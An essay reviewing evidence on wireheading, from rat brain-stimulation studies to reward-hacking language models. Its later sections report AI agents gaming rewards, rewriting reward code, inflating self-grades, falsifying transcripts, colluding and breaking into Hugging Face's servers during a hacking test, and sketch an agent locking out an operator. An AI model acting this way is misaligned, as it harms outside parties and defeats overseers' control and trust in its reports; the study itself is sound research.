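Late in 1953, a researcher in Donald Hebb's laboratory at McGill University discovered by accident that electrical stimulation of the brain could act as a reward. He was stimulating a rat's brain through an implanted electrode whenever the rat approached one corner of an enclosure. According to *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, a 1960s review from the University of Michigan, he more or less expected the rat to avoid the corner, but it kept going back.

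*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reports a controlled experiment, which NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* also describes. Olds and Milner put rats in a box with a large lever. For three hours, each press sent a brief current into the rat's brain, and then for 30 minutes the lever did nothing. They compared the share of 30-second intervals in which the rat pressed at least once during each period. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, a region near the middle of the brain, pressed regularly for long periods with no other reward. Rats avoided the current at some other sites, and at many it made no difference.

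Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reports how often rats pressed a pedal to stimulate different sites in their brains. When the pedal did nothing, rats pressed it about 25 times in the first hour and at most about five times an hour after that. With stimulation, the rate ranged from about 200 an hour at the front of the forebrain to 7,000 an hour at one site in the midbrain. To check that the rats weren't just pressing compulsively because they were shut in a small box, Olds had them run a maze to reach the pedal. They learned where the reward was and went to get it. Their first run of the day, before any stimulation that day, took over 100 seconds on average on day one and 12 seconds on day four.

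How long a rat kept pressing depended on where its electrode was. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus, a region that helps control hunger and other drives, pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then started again at the same rate. Another, with an electrode in the septal area, pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had access for only an hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when it had access all day, apparently because it had had enough.

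Valenstein and Beer (1964), in *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, gave one rat access to brain stimulation for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 presses a minute, or about 840,000 in total, and showed no sign of stopping when the experimenters ended the test.

Rats don't always want as much current as they can get, though. Stein and Ray (1959) gave two rats a pair of levers that both delivered stimulation. One lever also raised the current slightly for the next press, and the other lowered it. Over several hours, each rat switched between them often enough to keep the current within fairly narrow limits. A reward-maximiser whose reward rose with the current would have pressed only the lever that raised it. One possible explanation is that a stronger current also reaches nearby cells whose stimulation is unpleasant, which Olds thought was happening at some of his sites.

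### Food, pain and danger

In the best-known experiment, Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, gave hungry rats a choice between a lever for food and a lever for brain stimulation during a short daily session that was their only chance to eat. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus neglected the food to the point of starvation.

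Rats don't always choose stimulation over food. The rats had to fit all their eating into the same short session as the stimulation, whereas Valenstein and Beer's rat must have stopped to eat and drink, since it survived for 20 days. McMurray, Conway and Roitman (2017), in *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making*, let rats choose between stimulation and sugar pellets, and the rats either clearly preferred the sugar or had no preference.

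*Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* goes further and claims to refute the starvation story. The researchers stimulated a major reward pathway in rats continuously for up to six weeks. The rats lost some weight at first, but their weight stabilised within one to three weeks and then rose. This is good evidence that the stimulation itself doesn't stop rats from eating, but much weaker evidence about whether rats would choose stimulation over food, because these rats got the stimulation whether they ate or not.

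Rats will also accept pain to reach the lever. In an experiment Olds describes, a rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever and then had to cross an electrified grid to get three more at another. The experimenters raised the shock until the rat stopped crossing. Well-fed rats seeking stimulation tolerated far more painful shocks than rats seeking food after 24 hours without eating. Olds estimated that the drive for stimulation was in some cases at least twice as strong as a day's hunger.

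Newer experiments use optogenetics, which makes selected brain cells respond to light so that a laser can switch them on. In *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained mice to poke their noses into a hole to stimulate their own dopamine cells, which play a central role in reward. They then added a foot shock to every third stimulation. Some mice soon cut back, while others carried on. Both groups had worked about equally hard for the laser before the shocks began, so the strength of their motivation didn't explain the difference. The mice that carried on had a weaker response to the shock in a brain region involved in defence. When the researchers suppressed that region in the cautious mice, those mice also tolerated the shocks.

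These results show that animals will endure hardship and take risks to get direct reward, which is part of what Cohen and Byrnes expect of a self-rewarding AI. But none of these experiments tested whether animals that would cross a grid to reach a lever would also try to stop somebody from taking the lever away.

### People with electrodes

Russell Portenoy and colleagues published the clearest human case in the journal *Pain* in 1986. Surgeons had implanted an electrode in a woman's thalamus, a relay region deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. She found that it also produced erotic sensations. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family, and she developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She often tampered with the device to try to make it stronger. At times she begged her family to limit her access to it, but each time she soon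 demanded it back.

Her case bears on both questions. She spent most of her time on the reward and tried to get past the limit on it, which is wireheading in a fairly literal sense. She also resisted being without the device, but she had asked her family to take it away, so she partly wanted to give it up.

The other famous case is much harder to interpret. In 1972 the psychiatrist Robert Heath and his colleague Charles Moan described a young man who pressed a button up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when they disconnected him. He had a history of severe psychiatric problems and drug use, and Heath was using the electrodes to try to change his sexual orientation. The experiment was disturbing, and we can't conclude much about people in general from a single patient in that situation.

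Compulsive self-stimulation is very rare in people. *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement* mentions several groups that had implanted electrodes in patients by the early 1960s, but describes the patients' reports as sparse. Some patients felt "extreme euphoria", others felt less pain or a sense of well-being, and several said they wanted to marry the investigator. Surgeons have since implanted electrodes in well over 100,000 people, mostly to treat movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease, and only a few cases of compulsive use have been reported. This is only mildly reassuring because surgeons usually target other parts of the brain and most patients can't turn up the current as they like.

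### Wanting and liking

When a rat presses a lever for brain stimulation, it shows that it will work for the stimulation, but not necessarily that it enjoys it. *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015) nonetheless credits Olds and Milner with locating pleasure in the brain. The same doubt applies to the common picture of a wirehead as blissfully happy and therefore having no reason to bother anyone.

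The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish "wanting", the pull that makes an animal pursue something, from "liking", the pleasure of getting it. They found that rats with almost no dopamine left liked sugar without wanting it. These rats would not seek food and had to be fed, but they still licked their lips at a sweet taste as other rats do.

Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, produced a case of the opposite. They put rats in a chamber with a metal rod that gave a shock when touched. Whenever a rat came within two centimetres of the rod, a laser switched on cells in its amygdala, a region that helps give things emotional importance. Control rats soon learned to keep away and averaged fewer than two shocks a session. Rats whose laser acted on one type of cell averaged about 14, and they climbed over a barrier to get to the rod. When the researchers turned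 the laser off, contact with the rod fell to less than 15% of its earlier level.

To test whether the laser felt good enough to make up for the shocks, the researchers let the rats turn it on without the rod. About 40% never did so to any real extent, yet these rats had been attracted to the rod nearly as strongly as the others. The laser seems to have made them want the rod without being much of a reward in itself.

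People may also want something more without liking it more. *Sex differences in compulsive sexual behavior disorder* describes a brain-imaging study in which men with compulsive sexual behaviour reported more desire than other men when they watched explicit videos, but did not report liking the videos more. Berridge has also pointed out that Heath's patient showed little sign of intense pleasure, even though he pressed the button many times.

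This undermines the argument that a wireheaded system would be harmless because it would be content. If direct reward mainly increases wanting, the system would be more like Portenoy's patient, who kept trying to get more stimulation. We don't know whether an AI could like anything, but its danger to people depends on what it will do to get or keep its reward, whether or not it enjoys it.

### The experience machine

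Rats and patients who keep pressing for brain stimulation have already felt it. In Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment, people decide whether to plug into an "experience machine" before they have tried it. The machine can give them any experiences they like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. Once inside, they think it is all really happening. Nozick expected people to refuse, and concluded that they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. In the terms of the formal models, they have goals about the world as well as about what they perceive.

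When Dan Weijers put Nozick's scenario to students in a study published in 2014, 84% refused to enter the machine, some for reasons other than valuing reality. In the 1974 version, people come out every two years to choose their next experiences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 9% of those who refused objected to leaving the machine, giving reasons like "getting out every two years would be depressing".

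Another possible reason is status quo bias, a preference for the situation you are already in. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested this by reversing the choice. He asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in a machine, and to say whether they would want to disconnect. He told a third of them nothing about their real lives, a third that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and a third that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

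| What the students learned about their real lives | Share who would stay in the machine |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| Prisoner | 87% |
| Multimillionaire artist | 50% |

About half stayed even when they would have been wealthy outside. If contact with reality mattered more to people than anything else, most should have left in every case. Each group had only about 24 students, so a few different answers would have changed the percentages noticeably, but the results are still far from the 84% who refused to enter.

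Status quo bias may not be the whole explanation. A student who left the machine would lose everyone they had ever known, and one who stayed for that reason would be attached to those people, not to the status quo itself. De Brigard (2025) also considers risk aversion in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, since an unfamiliar life could turn out badly.

Weijers tried to remove these influences by asking about a stranger who, without knowing it, had already been spending half his time in a machine and half in reality. The answers split almost evenly between a machine life and a real one. So the large majority against the machine depends a lot on how the question is asked, but a substantial minority still chose reality when neither option was the status quo.

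The BBC's *'Experience machines'* (2024) describes a survey by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven in which about 29% of people said they would enter the machine. About 53% would take an "experience pill", which has a similar effect but lets them stay in the world, and 89% would take a pill that improves their abilities. Many people were apparently less bothered by artificial pleasure than by having to leave their lives behind to get it. All these surveys asked about an imaginary offer, and nobody knows how many people would refuse a real one.

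### What carries over to machines

The rats first pressed the lever by chance, received the reward and learned to press it again, without having worked out beforehand what it would do to them. A robot that hits its own reward button by accident early in training would learn in the same way. The people who refused the machine were judging a future life by their present values, as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent does. The rats are therefore better evidence about a system that has already been rewarded for tampering, and the surveys about one that can foresee what tampering would lead to. A superintelligence could fit both descriptions, and the evidence from people and animals doesn't show how it would then act.

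Evolved brains also have several competing drives. At some of the brain sites Olds stimulated, rats pressed the lever more when they were hungry, and at others when they had more male sex hormone. One castrated rat pressed readily at a low current when its hormone level was high, but when the level was low it wouldn't press even at more than three times that current. Competing drives can pull an animal away from the lever, and they gave Portenoy's patient a reason to ask for help. An agent that maximises a single reward has no other drive to pull it away, but a trained system with a mixture of motives might.

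Rats also have to sleep. The one that pressed for 26 hours stopped only when it was exhausted, and hardware with a steady power supply wouldn't need to stop at all. A rat can't rewrite its brain to remove the hunger that interrupts its pressing or to raise the limit on how much reward it can feel, while an AI that could edit its own code might do both. The AI might also use that ability to protect its other goals from the reward, which Portenoy's patient could attempt only by asking her family to hide the stimulator.

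Most importantly, a rat doesn't know where the current comes from. Valenstein and Beer could end their experiment at any time because the rat didn't know they could, and couldn't have stopped them if it had. A superintelligence would know who controlled its power supply, so the fact that rats don't defend their levers against experimenters is very little evidence that a superintelligence would leave people alone.

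## Experiments: learning systems given a way to reward themselves

A rat has to press the lever to find out what it does, but a simulated agent can have a model of its world that predicts the result in advance. Researchers can also work out the best possible behaviour for such an agent and compare it with what the agent does.

### Small agents in grids

The special tile in *AIXIjs* shows how a planning agent finds a shortcut. The agent starts by searching the grid for a tile that gives ordinary reward. When the special tile comes within its planning range of six steps, it drops the search and goes straight there. It has never stood on the tile, so its model of the grid must already include what the tile does. Once it reaches the tile, every observation comes with the maximum reward, and the agent has no incentive to do anything useful because no action can raise or lower its reward.

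Ring and Orseau's agent faced the same tie between actions when it couldn't die. This agent looks harmless for the same reason, since nothing in the grid can turn the reward off again. The outcome was also almost guaranteed, because the programmer wrote a reward-maximising planner and then put a far larger reward within its reach.

An agent can also get stuck on an easy reward without touching its own sensors or code. In a 2019 experiment that Metoyer describes, Yuri Burda and colleagues gave a curious agent a "noisy TV" and an action that changed the channel. The agent earned reward whenever it failed to predict what it would see next, so it could keep earning reward from an unpredictable screen indefinitely. The TV drastically slowed the agent's learning, although some agents still learned to collect the reward for the task. Orseau's worry about the detuned television was justified, at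 least for agents rewarded in this way.

Metoyer lists several other small learners with similar problems. Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) worked out when agents playing the video game Snake would develop "addictive" habits around a drug-like reward. Hilda Osei (2026) trained an agent that got a nearly perfect reading from a cheap sensor but never achieved what the sensor was supposed to measure. In most such experiments, the shortcut earns the most reward, so an agent that takes it is doing well when judged by reward.

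### A reward with a ceiling

A natural safeguard is to limit how much reward the shortcut can ever provide. An agent that can get more by doing its job seems to have no reason to stop doing it. Metoyer tested this idea with the door-and-key agents described at the start, which have a button that resets their simulated needs.

Each agent has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. A need is a number $h$ between 0 and 1. It starts at 0.5, grows a little at every step, and falls when the agent does something that relieves it. The overall drive is the sum of the squares,

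$$D = h_1^2 + h_2^2 + h_3^2,$$

which starts at $3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75$. The reward at each step is the amount by which the drive falls. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate values cancel:

$$(D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \dots + (D_{T-1} - D_T) = D_0 - D_T \le 0.75.$$

The total can't exceed 0.75 because the drive can't fall below zero. An agent can let a need grow and relieve it again, but the growth costs as much reward as the relief earns. The limit also holds when later rewards count for less. With a weight of $\gamma$ for each step relative to the one before, the total becomes

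$$D_0 - (1-\gamma)\left(D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-2} D_{T-1}\right) - \gamma^{T-1} D_T,$$

and neither of the subtracted terms can be negative.

The button sets all three needs to zero. Pressing it at the start earns the whole 0.75 in one step, and later presses can't raise that total. Solving the task earns up to 1 more, with a small deduction for time. An agent that presses once and then takes a typical shortest route of 17 steps gets about $0.75 + 0.98 = 1.73$, before discounting and a small loss from needs that grow back on the way. An agent that keeps pressing and never reaches the goal gets at most 0.75.

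That comparison could be misleading if needs grew so fast that walking to the goal lost more reward than it gained. Metoyer therefore replayed solutions on 200 layouts of each task. In the settings with a button, the best solution he found was worth at least 1.46 after discounting on every layout. Abandoning the task was not the best policy on any layout he checked.

The agents with the button still failed to learn the task. As already mentioned, they succeeded in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 without the button. A second task required them to fetch a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. They solved it in none of 20 runs with the button and in all 20 without the button. In the first task, agents with the button usually found the key and picked it up (in 73–92% of episodes), but rarely opened the door (14–17%).

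These agents didn't press the button often enough to seem addicted to it. They had seven possible actions, so an agent acting at random would press it on about 14% of steps. When needs grew slowly, the trained agents pressed it on 6% or 10% of steps, depending on a training setting. When needs grew faster, they pressed it on 27% or 19%. Their choices overall stayed close to random. They still collected 93–96% of the reward available from their needs, but less than half of the total reward available.

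Metoyer offers an explanation but hasn't tested it. An untrained agent acts almost at random, so it presses the button about 91 times in a full-length episode. This keeps its needs low and already earns it nearly all the reward that pressing can provide. It still has to learn how to reach the goal, but it reaches the goal so rarely that the frequent small rewards for pressing may obscure the reward for getting there.

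Penalizing the agent for each press solved the problem. All runs in this table use the first task, the slower growth of needs and the same training settings.

| What the agent could earn or do | Runs solved, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Reward for the task only | 11 |
| Reward for the task and for relieving needs, no button | 20 |
| The same, with a free button | 1 |
| The same, with a button costing 0.01 per press | 3 |
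| The same, with a button costing 0.1 per press | 20 |
| The same, with a button costing 1 per press | 20 |

Reward for relieving needs helped the agents as long as they couldn't provide it themselves. Once they could, they did worse than with no such reward. On a simplified grid, an ideal agent would stop pressing to reward itself at a penalty of about 0.011, and the trained agents recovered at a penalty somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1. Metoyer had expected only 3 of 20 runs to succeed at a penalty of 0.1, so the fix worked better than he predicted. But it works only if the agent can't avoid the penalty, and a system that controlled its whole reward channel could remove it.

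Some agents without a button also did badly by their own standard. When needs grew fast, nine out of ten kept trying to pick up and drop the key, which relieved one need while the other two rose towards their maximum. This is reward hacking without wireheading. These agents averaged about −0.94, while solving the task was worth at least 0.97 on every sampled layout. The habit didn't last in the second task, and switching off a common adjustment to the training signal eliminated it in the first.

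The study is a single-author preprint that tested one learning algorithm, in almost the same configuration throughout, on two simple tasks. More or less randomness in training might have changed the result. Metoyer wrote down his predictions before the runs that tested them, and he reports that 9 of his 23 hypotheses failed. This makes me more inclined to believe the basic finding, which is large and appeared in both tasks. It is good evidence that a learner can turn away from its task when it has no incentive to, but weak evidence about a system that can calculate what it would give up.

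It also complicates the proposal to keep an AI safe by satisfying it with few resources, because a satisfied learner may never become competent. Although the ceiling limits what the agent can gain, the total would fall to $0.75 - 3 = -2.25$ if all three needs grew back to 1. An agent that could foresee this would still have a reason to stop people from taking its button away.

### Agents trained inside simulated worlds

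Engineers often train a robot's controller inside a learned simulator, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action. This is much faster than using a real robot, and the robot can't break anything while it practises. But this training also produces controllers that do well in the simulator and badly in the real world.

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber reported an early example in 2018, with an agent that exploited errors in its own learned simulation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) traces the set phrase "model exploitation" to the period after their work, though researchers had described related problems before. The paper defines exploitation as a reversal in how the simulator ranks two policies, or rules for choosing actions. If $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the policies and $V$ is their value, this means that

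$$V_{\text{simulated}}(\pi_1) > V_{\text{simulated}}(\pi_2) \quad \text{but} \quad V_{\text{real}}(\pi_1) < V_{\text{real}}(\pi_2).$$

Suppose a reckless way of walking is worth 0.9 in a simulator but only 0.1 on real ground, while a careful one is worth 0.6 in both. A robot trained only in the simulator becomes reckless, because it never falls over on real ground and corrects itself.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) found almost exactly this in simulators built for a four-legged robot. The researchers trained the simulators on 10,000 recorded moments of walking, none of which contained a fall. Controllers trained inside them fell in at most about one of 512 imagined episodes (0.2%). The same controllers fell in all 80 episodes run in a conventional physics simulation. The learned simulators had accurately predicted the movements in other recordings, so an ordinary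 accuracy test would have missed the problem.

The controllers had moved into situations that the simulators' training data barely covered. Their simulated states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from that data than those of the original, working controller. Rebuilding the simulator with five predictors that shared part of one network didn't fix this. One controller trained in the rebuilt simulator avoided falling by standing still instead of walking, and another fell every time.

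Robot arms have a similar problem. *WoVR* (2026) describes how small prediction errors add up over a simulated episode until the controller can exploit them. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, treats this kind of exploitation as the most demanding test of a simulator, because a controller that searches for high scores can find errors that passive checks miss. For example, a simulator might reward a grasp that is physically impossible.

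Engineers can use that search to improve the simulator. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, treat training as a contest in which one side looks for policies that expose the simulator's errors and the other corrects those errors. This cut prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the situations that mattered most. Controllers trained only in the improved simulators did nearly as well as possible in the real environments.

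These failures are weaker evidence for a retreat into simulated worlds than they first appear, because engineers put the controllers in the simulators and never gave them a choice between a simulated success and a real one. The controllers are more like someone who learns to drive in a video game with unrealistic brakes than someone who plugs into the experience machine. But the failures do support one of the concerns about model-based goals. An agent may want real paperclips and still pursue imaginary ones if its planning leads it to situations its model gets wrong. A more capable system would probably have a better model, but it would also search that model harder for high scores.

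### Language models that grade themselves

A system can control its reward more simply by grading its own work, which requires no knowledge of sensors or hardware. Africa and Ting call the proof described at the start their wireheading dominance lemma. It assumes that manipulation is always possible and always earns the maximum reward of 1, while honest work earns less. If honest work earns 0.2, the system gives up at least 0.8 with each honest step.

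Self-grading fits these conditions closely because a model can always give itself a 1, while an honest grade for an imperfect answer has to be lower.

Africa and Ting trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, doing single-digit arithmetic and summarising news in one sentence. In one version, the models' own grades set their reward. In another, the models graded themselves, but the reward was based on the correct answer or a reference summary. In a third, they didn't grade themselves. Comparing the first two versions separates the effect of controlling the reward from ordinary overconfidence.

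Grade inflation is the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summaries, it was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and about 0.55 when it didn't, so most of the inflation was present without an incentive, and control over the reward added about 0.37. On film reviews, inflation was only about 0.20 when the grade set the reward. When the grade didn't set the reward, inflation was close to zero or negative on both film reviews and arithmetic, where the right answer is clear.

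Disconnecting the grade from the reward helped a lot, but it didn't make the models good judges of their summaries. Africa and Ting also warn that this separation might not be enough for a more capable model. If such a model knew that people used its grades to decide whether to deploy it, it could inflate them even without a reward.

The collapse in the quality of the summaries is harder to interpret. When the grade was the entire reward, a model that gave itself a 1 scored the same whether its summary was excellent or nonsense, so its training gave it no reason to keep its summaries good. Unlike Metoyer's agents, these models couldn't have earned more reward by doing their task. Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a system can wirehead and still do useful work.

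### From small cheats to rewriting the reward

The self-grading models had the opportunity to tamper in every round of training. Denison and colleagues (2024) tested whether models would tamper in a way they hadn't been trained to. They trained language models in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to game, then gave them access to the code that computed their reward. Some models rewrote the code, in less than 1% of attempts. Neither retraining the models not to game the earlier environments nor training them to be harmless eliminated this behavior completely.

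*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies, including this work. Three of the reviewers independently judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered the subject adequately and applied outside the laboratory. They rated Denison's evidence "weakly plausible", meaning that it supports the risk but has significant weaknesses. The main weakness is that the series of environments was artificial, and ordinary training might never lead a model from small cheats to rewriting its reward in the same way.

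That seems a fair verdict on how often to expect this behaviour. It matters less for whether the behaviour is possible, since one clear case can establish that. The review also covers only models available up to mid-2025, so it doesn't show how often current models would do the same. According to Metoyer, Alexander Pan and colleagues found in 2022 that more capable agents exploited badly designed rewards more, and that the increase was sometimes sudden. A low rate in an older model is therefore weak evidence that newer models will rarely do it.

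### The safety gridworlds, rerun with language models

In 2017 researchers at DeepMind published the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small games that each test for one kind of unsafe behaviour. The agent receives a reward, while a separate, hidden score measures what the designers wanted. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the games into text and gave them to four language models without further training.

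In one game, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes but can use a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. The bucket works like a simple delusion box, because it changes what the agent sees without watering the plants.

| Model | Reward the agent saw | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.8 | 3.8 |

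Three of the four models had a much higher observed reward than they had earned by watering. This is what we would expect if they used the bucket, but it doesn't show that they were trying to get unearned reward. The prompts described only the grid, the agent and the possible moves, not the goal or the source of reward, so a model might have used the bucket without understanding its effect.

Çağatan and Zhao tested how much the missing instructions mattered in another game, where a boat earns reward for crossing arrows on a circular track, whether it completes laps or goes back and forth over one arrow. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48 without being told, so some of the difference in scores came from the models themselves.

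The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the games. In the boat game, every model learned to go back and forth. The two largest ended with a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. Prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory of past moves and finer feedback on individual steps didn't prevent this kind of failure in the games where the researchers tried them.

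Çağatan and Zhao blame a failure to explore, since the models found a rewarding habit at once and never sampled a full lap. But their figures suggest another reason why training didn't correct the habit. The untrained model that completed laps received a visible reward of about 24, hardly more than the 22 from going back and forth. In Metoyer's tasks, by contrast, the agents gave up more than half of the available reward.

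Neither of the tasks that showed a gap after training involved tampering with observations or the reward channel. The researchers left the tomato game out of the training, so we don't know whether practice would have taught a model to rely on the bucket.

### Whether a self-rewarding system would resist being cut off

In another game from the same set, the agent has to cross a grid to reach a goal, and a tile along the way may shut it down. It is supposed neither to avoid the tile nor to disable the off-switch. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden score of about 41, but the record of its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect. It walked straight into the switch and concluded that it must have picked something up, so its high score is not evidence that it accepted shutdown.

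Other researchers have tested how models respond to shutdown. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes an earlier study in which some advanced models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. In the paper's own experiment, a very small model chooses between the words KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios. The paper acknowledges that choosing KEEP doesn't show that the model wants to survive.

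Uuk and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about two prominent studies of self-preservation. Both studies put models in artificial crises and gave them strong hints about what was at stake, so role-playing or following instructions could explain much of the models' behavior. One study tested 16 models, but in its scenarios a model could achieve its goal only by acting harmfully.

All these systems had a job or a set of values to protect, rather than a reward they were giving themselves. No one tried to take the reward away from the self-rewarding systems in this section. Metoyer's button was always available, and Africa and Ting's models could always write down another top grade. There doesn't appear to be a published experiment in which a system that already rewards itself could stop people from cutting off its reward.

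Such an experiment would not be hard to build in a grid. An agent could stand on a tile that gives a reward of 1 per step, while an operator has a 1% chance at each step of permanently removing the tile. The agent could also leave the tile, giving up its reward while it works to lock the operator out. If the agent values each step's reward at 0.99 of the previous step's, staying put is worth about 50 and permanent safety is worth 100. An ideal agent would go without reward for up to 34 steps to lock the operator out, even if the operator could still remove the tile during that time. As in the earlier calculation, an agent that values each step's reward at only 0.9 of the previous step's wouldn't go without reward for even one step.

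The experiment would have to give the agent no other task, because an agent with other work might lock the operator out just to finish it. A trained agent might also leave the door open because, like Metoyer's agents, which never reached their goal, it hadn't learned what was in its interest. Researchers would have to compare it with the ideal agent before treating its inaction as a sign of safety. Even a clear result wouldn't show what a system would do if it understood that the operator was a person, because this agent's only opponent would be a line of code.

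## Frontier models in use: where the pursuit of a score has led

Frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, now work on real computers, so their pursuit of a score can affect people outside the experiment. In July 2026, a large group of them got out of their test environment and into another company's servers while pursuing a test score.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent, a copy of a model that can run commands on a computer, gets a target program with a known weakness. It must use that weakness to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Under the instructions, an agent fails if it gets in any other way. From July 7, OpenAI ran the test with tens of thousands of agents, and intended each to work alone without open internet access.

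METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a Redwood Research employee to OpenAI for six days to study what happened next. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified weakness, an unintended result of how they built the test. One agent with such a task left a request for help in a system that the other agents also used. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By July 13 about 1,200 agents had joined in, and about 700 of them had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and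 datasets. OpenAI says in its technical report that agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

About 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, running with reduced safeguards.

Within hours of finding one another, the agents had a way to work out the flag for any task without breaking into the target. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag they hadn't earned. OpenAI wasn't running that check, so as METR understands it, an agent could have got a perfect score by submitting the flag, without attacking anyone.

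The agents already had the easy hack that, according to Bach's "theorem", they should prefer, but they didn't trust it and spent days on much harder work instead. An agent that doubts its reward is secure has a reason to keep going, as Cohen argued about far more capable systems. Their doubt was mistaken, but it still led to a serious attack on a company that had nothing to do with the scoring.

### Hiding from the scorer

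To get past the check they imagined, the agents tried to swap in easier targets, falsify their transcripts and interfere with the grading. METR found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, or around half by looser criteria. About 7% of the transcripts contain falsified records. All the falsifications METR found were small tests, and it saw no agent find a general way past the scorer during the period it studied.

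The agents were mostly hiding from a program, and METR found only rare and weak reasoning about evading people, although some agents attached bland, false descriptions to malicious files. The agents made little effort to disguise their written reasoning, which would have given them away to anyone who read it. They also didn't report what was going on. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting people, and none of those agents did so.

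Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back. One refused to take part. When another asked the group whether it should email a researcher for access to a dataset, a third vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person. Such misgivings rarely made much difference. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

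### The scorer or the answers

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI similarly says that agents inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks. METR, however, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer. It had an AI model label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during the hour when the most agents joined.

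| Reason for joining the attack | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 must have had both of the top two reasons, so the disagreement is about which mattered more. The labelling model judged that about 60% of the agents were mainly after the scorer, and about 30% were mainly after solutions or earlier attempts. METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and warns that the two motives were hard to separate. An agent might read the record of an earlier attempt to copy its answer or to see how the scorer had treated it.

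METR's interpretation fits the rest of the evidence better. Many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, and they could work out the flags without help. An answer key would have added little, but they could have learned from details of the scorer how to make a flag look honest.

If the agents wanted the answers, they were cheating much like a student who steals the answer sheet, without tampering with the scorer. If they wanted to fool or alter the scorer, they were trying to control their reward channel, which is closer to wireheading. They did not withdraw from the outside world in either case.

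The July agents had little opportunity to do this, because OpenAI's systems calculated their score elsewhere. Africa and Ting's self-grading models, by contrast, could write down a top grade, and the agent in *AIXIjs* could step onto a tile that fixed its reward. To seek their score, the July agents had to act on other computers, and an observer who couldn't read their reasoning would have seen an ordinary hacking campaign.

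The incident doesn't show what the agents would have done with a scorer they controlled. They probably wouldn't have guarded it for long, since an agent's run ends soon after it submits its answer. After that, like Ring and Orseau's bridge-building agent, it would have had nothing left to protect. A system that expected to collect a score for years would have a reason to keep guarding its scorer.

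### Copies that helped one another

The July agents cooperated on a large scale, although Mallen's analysis of reward-seekers had offered some hope that copies of an AI would struggle to do so if each wanted reward only for itself. Some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, so that others could learn about the test. Others arranged for information about the scorer to reach the group after their own runs had ended, too late to use it themselves. METR looked for agents that took from the group while working only on their own tasks, and didn't notice any.

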